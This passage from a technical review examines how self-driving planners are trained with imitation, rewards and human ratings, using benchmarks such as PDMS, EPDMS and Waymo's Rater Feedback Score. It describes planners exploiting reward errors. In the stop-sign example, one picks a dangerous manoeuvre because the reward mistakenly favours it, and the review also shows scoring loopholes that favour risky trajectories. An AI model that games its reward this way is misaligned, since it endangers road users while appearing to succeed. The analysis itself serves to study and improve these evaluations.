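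The filter exists because breaking a rule is sometimes right. A driver may have to cross the centre line to pass a parked lorry, and a planner that does the same shouldn't lose points. But the filter treats bad driving the same way. Lian and colleagues show a driver in Singapore travelling the wrong way in the opposite lane and one in Las Vegas turning left against a traffic light. If the Las Vegas driver scores zero for the light, a planner that stops gets no credit for stopping, and may even lose points if the benchmark counts the wait as lost progress.

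The filter also ignores how serious the violation is. Outside junctions, a trajectory fails the lane-keeping test if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for two seconds. If the human fails this test by drifting slightly too far, no planner is penalised for failing it in that scene, even one that drives in the wrong lane.

Guo and colleagues measured the effect on the training data of GTRS-Dense, a planner whose scorer learns from 16,384 candidate trajectories per scene. The program that labels the candidates uses the same filter, so when the human violates a test, the label changes for every candidate that failed that test. This happened in 12,576 of the 103,288 training scenes, or about 12%.

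| Test the human failed | Training scenes | Typical number of candidates that had failed, out of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 | 14,391 |
| Traffic lights | 2,156 | 16,380 |
| Driving direction | 876 | 16,317 |
| Time to collision | 18 | 16,384 |
| At-fault collision | 10 | 16,384 |

In the lane-keeping cases, the candidates that the filter excused typically strayed about six metres from the centre of the route at their furthest point. The scorer therefore learned to treat such trajectories as acceptable in scenes where the human had drifted too far. In most of the traffic-light and collision cases, nearly every candidate had failed, so the filter removed less useful information.

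The trained scorer was worse in these situations. It ranked a trajectory that kept to the lane above one that didn't about 71% of the time in test scenes where the human had failed the lane-keeping test, and 98% of the time in comparable scenes where the human had passed. Some of that gap could come from the scenes, since a place where people leave their lane may be harder to judge.

To test the cause, Guo and colleagues trained the planner for another 300 steps with the original labels restored. They then scored it without the filter and compared it with a copy that had continued training on the filtered labels. The planner with restored labels scored 2.5 to 3.5 points higher on lane keeping in test scenes where the human had failed at least one of five tests, and 0.3 to 0.7 points higher in other scenes. But its successive plans became less consistent, and the total EPDMS showed no clear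 difference.

Removing the filter would again penalise planners for sensible manoeuvres around obstacles. A less drastic change would compare the size of the violations, as subdominance does, and excuse a planner only for straying as far as the human did.

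## Combining imitation with rewards and human ratings

Recordings of human driving contain bad habits and very few crashes, while hand-written rewards have loopholes and missing terms. Because the weaknesses differ, many developers train a planner on both. The reward can discourage the drivers' bad habits, and the recordings can discourage manoeuvres that score well but hardly anyone would make. Some developers also ask people to rate several possible trajectories for a scene, and train the planner towards the highly rated ones instead of the one the driver chose.

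### A reward with a penalty for leaving human driving

Most combined methods maximise some version of

J(π) = E[r(τ)] − λ × D(π, π_H).

The first term is the average reward of the trajectories that the policy π chooses. D measures how far its choices depart from those of human drivers, π_H, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. If λ is zero, the planner is trained only on the reward and exploits any errors in it that turn up during training. A very large λ makes the planner imitate human drivers, including their bad habits.

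A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(τ)/π_H(τ)) over the policy's own choices. The policy that maximises J then chooses each trajectory with a probability proportional to

π_H(τ) × exp(r(τ)/λ).

Suppose that 30% of drivers stop fully at a stop sign, almost 70% roll through, and one in 10,000 makes an odd and dangerous manoeuvre. The reward is 0 for rolling through, 0.5 for stopping and, by mistake, 1 for the dangerous manoeuvre.

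| λ | Rolls through | Stops fully | Odd manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.9% | 31.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 58.6% | 41.4% | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 16.0% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.9% | 4.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 12.0% | 88.0% |

As λ falls from 10 to 0.1, the planner corrects the drivers' habit, but the odd manoeuvre also becomes more common. Lowering λ to 0.05 makes the planner choose that manoeuvre most of the time. An engineer who doesn't know about the error in the reward can't calculate the value of λ at which this switch happens.

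### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) was an early large-scale test of combining imitation with reinforcement learning on simple rewards. The researchers trained a policy this way on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving and grouped the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone could do well in the easier scenarios, which the recordings cover well. In the most challenging ones, the combination reduced failures by more than 38% compared with imitation alone.

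More recent work applies the same idea to planners that use large pretrained models. *ReCogDrive* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language model that interprets the camera image and a diffusion planner that turns the interpretation into a trajectory. The diffusion planner first learns by imitation. But Li and colleagues point out that if some drivers in a scene turn and others go straight, a planner trained to minimise its distance from all of them may choose a path in between, which nobody drove and which may leave the road.

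The planner then goes through reinforcement learning on PDMS with GRPO, which favours trajectories with above-average scores. A second term in the loss rewards the planner for still giving a high probability to trajectories generated by a reference policy. Unlike the penalty in the stop-sign example, this term discourages the planner from abandoning what the reference policy would do, and only indirectly from doing something new.

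| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.3 | 95.1 | 94.3 | 81.1 | 86.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, imitation weight 0.001 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 78.9 | 85.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, imitation weight 0.01 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 83.5 | 89.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, imitation weight 0.1 | 98.1 | 97.2 | 94.0 | 83.4 | 88.6 |

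With the middle weight, reinforcement learning raised PDMS by 2.8 points. Much of the gain probably came from staying on the road, because the car left it in 2.2% of scenes, down from 4.9%. The collision score hardly changed.

With the smallest imitation weight, the planner's score on PDMS, the reward it was training on, fell below its level before reinforcement learning began. Li and colleagues call this a training collapse. It differs from reward exploitation, which would have raised the PDMS score. The imitation term is therefore useful even when the reward is perfect, because it keeps training stable.

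Even without a collapse, the planner may exploit the reward. Li and colleagues judged the weights by PDMS, so their comparison could favour a weight that raises PDMS through exploitation. Zhu and colleagues later found that a smaller version of ReCogDrive kept to its lane less well after reinforcement learning, even though its PDMS had risen. A developer could choose λ using a measure that the planner doesn't train on, such as lane keeping or closed-loop collisions.

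An explicit penalty isn't always necessary for stability. The planner in *NoRD* trains on PDMS without one, and its score rose from 76.7 to 85.6. Its fixed set of human-derived motions limits how unusual a trajectory can be, and the training method limits how much the planner can change in each update. Like DriveFine, it also omits GRPO's division by the spread of scores. With that division, the score rose only to 77.2, because scenes where some attempts succeeded and others failed had less influence on training.

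### When the human drove badly

A penalty for deviating from human driving suppresses rare manoeuvres whether they are dangerous or better than what most people do, so it also preserves common bad habits. In the stop-sign example, if only 0.5% of drivers stopped fully and the rest rolled through, the planner would stop more often than it rolled through only if the reward for stopping exceeded the reward for rolling by more than λ × ln 199, or about 5.3λ.

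Lian and colleagues' method, PaIR-Drive, tries to avoid this conflict by training two networks in parallel. One learns to reproduce the human's trajectory, and the other starts from that trajectory and learns to change it, for example by moving left or right, speeding up or slowing down. It makes these changes step by step, producing a branching tree of alternatives. The benchmark scores these alternatives, and reinforcement learning makes the better changes more likely. The imitation loss applies only to the first network, so it doesn't pull the second one back towards the human's mistakes.

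On the road, there is no human trajectory to start from, so the second network modifies the imitation planner's output. Another network, similar in role to DriveReward, predicts each alternative's score and picks one. Developers can replace the imitation planner without retraining the second network.

Lian and colleagues compared this design with ordinary fine-tuning, in which reinforcement learning (GRPO) follows imitation in the same network.

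| Planner and training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Comfort | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, imitation only | 97.7 | 92.8 | 79.2 | 100 | 84.0 |
| Transfuser, then GRPO | 98.0 | 94.7 | 88.5 | 100 | 87.9 |
| Transfuser with PaIR-Drive | 99.1 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 93.1 | 89.7 |
| DiffusionDrive, imitation only | 98.2 | 96.2 | 82.2 | 100 | 88.1 |
| DiffusionDrive with PaIR-Drive | 99.1 | 97.6 | 88.3 | 94.1 | 91.2 |

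PaIR-Drive scores 1.8 points higher than sequential training and has fewer collisions, but its ride is rougher. About 7% of its trajectories with Transfuser fail a comfort test that almost every other planner passes. Successive plans are also less consistent, with a consistency score of 74.2, compared with 89.3 after ordinary fine-tuning.

PaIR-Drive's lead may not come from parallel training alone, because the system also has the network that picks among alternatives. Adding just that network to DiffusionDrive raised its PDMS from 88.1 to 90.2, only one point below the full system's ordinary result of 91.2. Lian and colleagues argue that the network isn't decisive, because the full system reaches 94.0, but that figure comes from a best-of-six procedure.

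In a test of whether the method corrects bad human driving, the second network received the human's recorded trajectory instead of a planner's output. The test covered scenes where the human's PDMS was below 85 and scenes where the human's EPDMS was below 80.

| Scenes and measure | Recorded human | After PaIR-Drive's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Human PDMS below 85: total | 82.3 | 83.9 |
| Human PDMS below 85: progress | 60.1 | 62.5 |
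| Human EPDMS below 80: total | 50.0 | 60.8 |
| Human EPDMS below 80: traffic lights | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| Human EPDMS below 80: lane keeping | 46.2 | 66.5 |
| Human EPDMS below 80: consistency between plans | 56.6 | 49.3 |

The first set of scenes provides little evidence about unsafe driving, because the human drivers in it lost points almost entirely for being slow. About 1.0 of the 1.6 points gained came from going further. If a driver had slowed down for a hazard that PDMS doesn't measure, the change made the driving worse.

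The EPDMS results are better evidence, because running a red light or leaving the lane is more clearly a fault. The benchmark's human filter would excuse a planner for repeating these violations, but PaIR-Drive removed some of them, including about a quarter of the traffic-light failures. However, a car on the road wouldn't know the trajectory a human was about to drive, so the test shows that the network can improve a given trajectory but doesn't show how the complete planner would perform in these scenes.

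*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* trains the planner on high-scoring alternatives as well as the recorded human trajectory. In 61.3% of scenes, its archive of 317 million possible paths contained one that scored higher than the human's. However, all but 160 of the 45,413 human trajectories that scored below 95 lost weighted points only on progress, so the higher-scoring path was usually one that went further.

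Refinement can also make a good trajectory worse. In a test of the paper's refinement step, 1,660 of the 4,234 candidates that had scored below 95 rose above that threshold, but 378 of the 3,958 that had already reached it fell below, including 146 that dropped to zero.

### Asking people to rate trajectories

Human ratings can identify good driving in situations that a hand-written score handles badly. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a Waymo dataset of 4,021 unusual driving scenes, including debris on the road, cyclists losing control and pedestrians directing traffic. They argue that PDMS works poorly in such scenes because it needs the position of every obstacle, which is hard to define for a flock of birds, and because it penalises leaving the road even when that avoids an accident.

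For each scene, people select the moment when the car has to make an important decision. A forecasting network generates up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds, and a program reduces them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. Trained raters choose three of these, at least one of which must show good driving, and score each from 0 to 10. Each trajectory starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when a trajectory has several faults.

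The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) then compares a planner's trajectory with the three rated ones. After three seconds, a planner can be up to 4 metres ahead of or behind a rated trajectory, or 1 metre to either side, and still receive its full rating. After five seconds, these tolerances are 7.2 and 1.8 metres. They shrink by up to half at low speeds. Outside the tolerance, the score is

s × 0.1^(d − 1),

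where s is the rating, and d is the forward or sideways error divided by its tolerance, whichever is larger. If the rating is 10 and the planner is 1.3 metres to the side after three seconds, d is 1.3 and the score is about 5. The benchmark takes the highest of the three results at each time, averages the two times, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) differs from distance to the recorded drive when a scene has more than one good solution. Suppose a van blocks the lane and the recorded driver waits behind it. Raters give 8 for waiting and 10 for steering safely around the van. A planner that steers around it has a large distance error but an RFS of 10. Across 19 planners submitted to Waymo's leaderboard, the two measures were only loosely related, and one planner with one of the smallest distance errors had a lower RFS than most of the others.

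Xu and colleagues don't report how often raters preferred another trajectory to the recorded drive, and the three rated trajectories come from a network, not from the recording. The recordings also mix human driving with driving by Waymo's own system. *Poutine* (2025) provides indirect evidence, reporting that a planner trained without ratings had an RFS of 8.12 on the validation scenes, nearly matching Waymo's "expert ground-truth" score. If the expert score is for the recorded drives, they averaged well below 10. This could mean that raters saw faults in them, that no trajectory got full marks in some scenes, or that some recorded drives were reasonable but unlike any of the three rated trajectories.

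Poutine was then trained on RFS, using fewer than 500 rated moments. It won Waymo's 2025 challenge with a score of 7.99 on the hidden test. AutoVLA, which also used reinforcement learning but rewarded closeness to the recorded drive, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute the larger gain from Poutine's reinforcement learning mainly to its reward, although the two planners also used different training data.

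By October 2026, the highest published score was 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026), which gives the previous best as 8.079. Their planner, Alpamayo 1.5, writes a short explanation of the scene before it generates a trajectory. Seo and Joa left the planner unchanged and trained small networks to decide how strongly the explanation should influence each of the ten steps that produce the trajectory. On validation scenes held out from training, this raised RFS from 8.236 to 8.303. Always doubling the explanation's influence lowered RFS to 7.973.

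### What ratings miss

The point deductions are small for serious faults. A trajectory whose only fault is a safety violation would lose 2 points and score 8, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. Optimising these ratings would therefore do little to steer a planner towards the slower, safer trajectory. Raters may deduct more if a dangerous trajectory also reacts too late or breaks the law, but the basic deductions have the same weakness as the low crash penalties that Knox and colleagues criticised.

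The tolerances can also hide important differences. Suppose the best-rated trajectory leaves a cyclist 1.5 metres of space and gets 10, while another leaves 0.3 metres and gets 4. A planner that leaves 0.6 metres is within a metre of the first trajectory, so at 40 km/h or more it also gets 10 under the rule in Waymo's paper, which takes the highest result. *NTR* (2026) and *MTR-VP* (2025) instead describe RFS as using the closest rated trajectory, which would give this planner 4.

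RFS scores the planner's position only at three and five seconds. The planner can brake sharply, accelerate again and still be in the right place at both times. The raters' criteria cover sudden braking, but the raters applied them to other trajectories, not the planner's.

The minimum RFS score of 4 makes risky choices more attractive. Suppose a manoeuvre would deserve a rating of 10 half the time and 0 the other half, while a cautious alternative always deserves 6. The risky manoeuvre should lose with an average of 5, but RFS counts its failures as 4, which raises its average to 7. The minimum also gives a planner that narrowly misses a good trajectory the same score as one that drives into a crowd, so training can't teach a planner to tell them apart.

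These loopholes follow from the formula, and a higher RFS can't show whether planners use them. In Seo and Joa's closed-loop tests, their method passed 262 of 300 simulated scenes, and the original planner passed 252. But for those tests they had trained the method to stay close to recorded drives, so the result isn't evidence about the effects of training on ratings.

Some errors come from how raters see the scene. They judge each trajectory against the recorded motion of other road users, so a safe merge can look like a collision, as in log replay. They also select the moment when the car has already started to respond, for example by braking, so a planner may score well by continuing that response, as in the copycat problem.

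Rating the planner's own output would close some of these gaps, as it did in Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments, but raters would have to repeat the work whenever the planner changed.

### What each method assumes about the drivers

Penalizing a planner for departing from human driving assumes that people usually drive well. In situations where most people don't, the reward has to be right, and large enough relative to λ to outweigh the penalty. ReCogDrive also assumes that its reference policy drives well, because its penalty compares the new planner's output with that policy's output rather than with the recordings. If the reference policy had learned to stay stopped whenever the car was stopped, the penalty would discourage the new planner from unlearning that shortcut.

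PaIR-Drive allows for driver mistakes but assumes that a good trajectory is near the one the driver chose. This is reasonable when the driver drifts out of the lane, since a small sideways change corrects the mistake, but less so when the driver turns against a red light and should have waited. Training on high-scoring alternatives assumes less about the driver but depends more on the score, including the credit it gives for progress.

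Human ratings can identify good driving even when the recorded driver drove badly, provided that the raters recognise it and the list of candidates includes it. A forecasting network generates that list, and because such networks learn from recorded traffic, the list may omit options that drivers rarely take.
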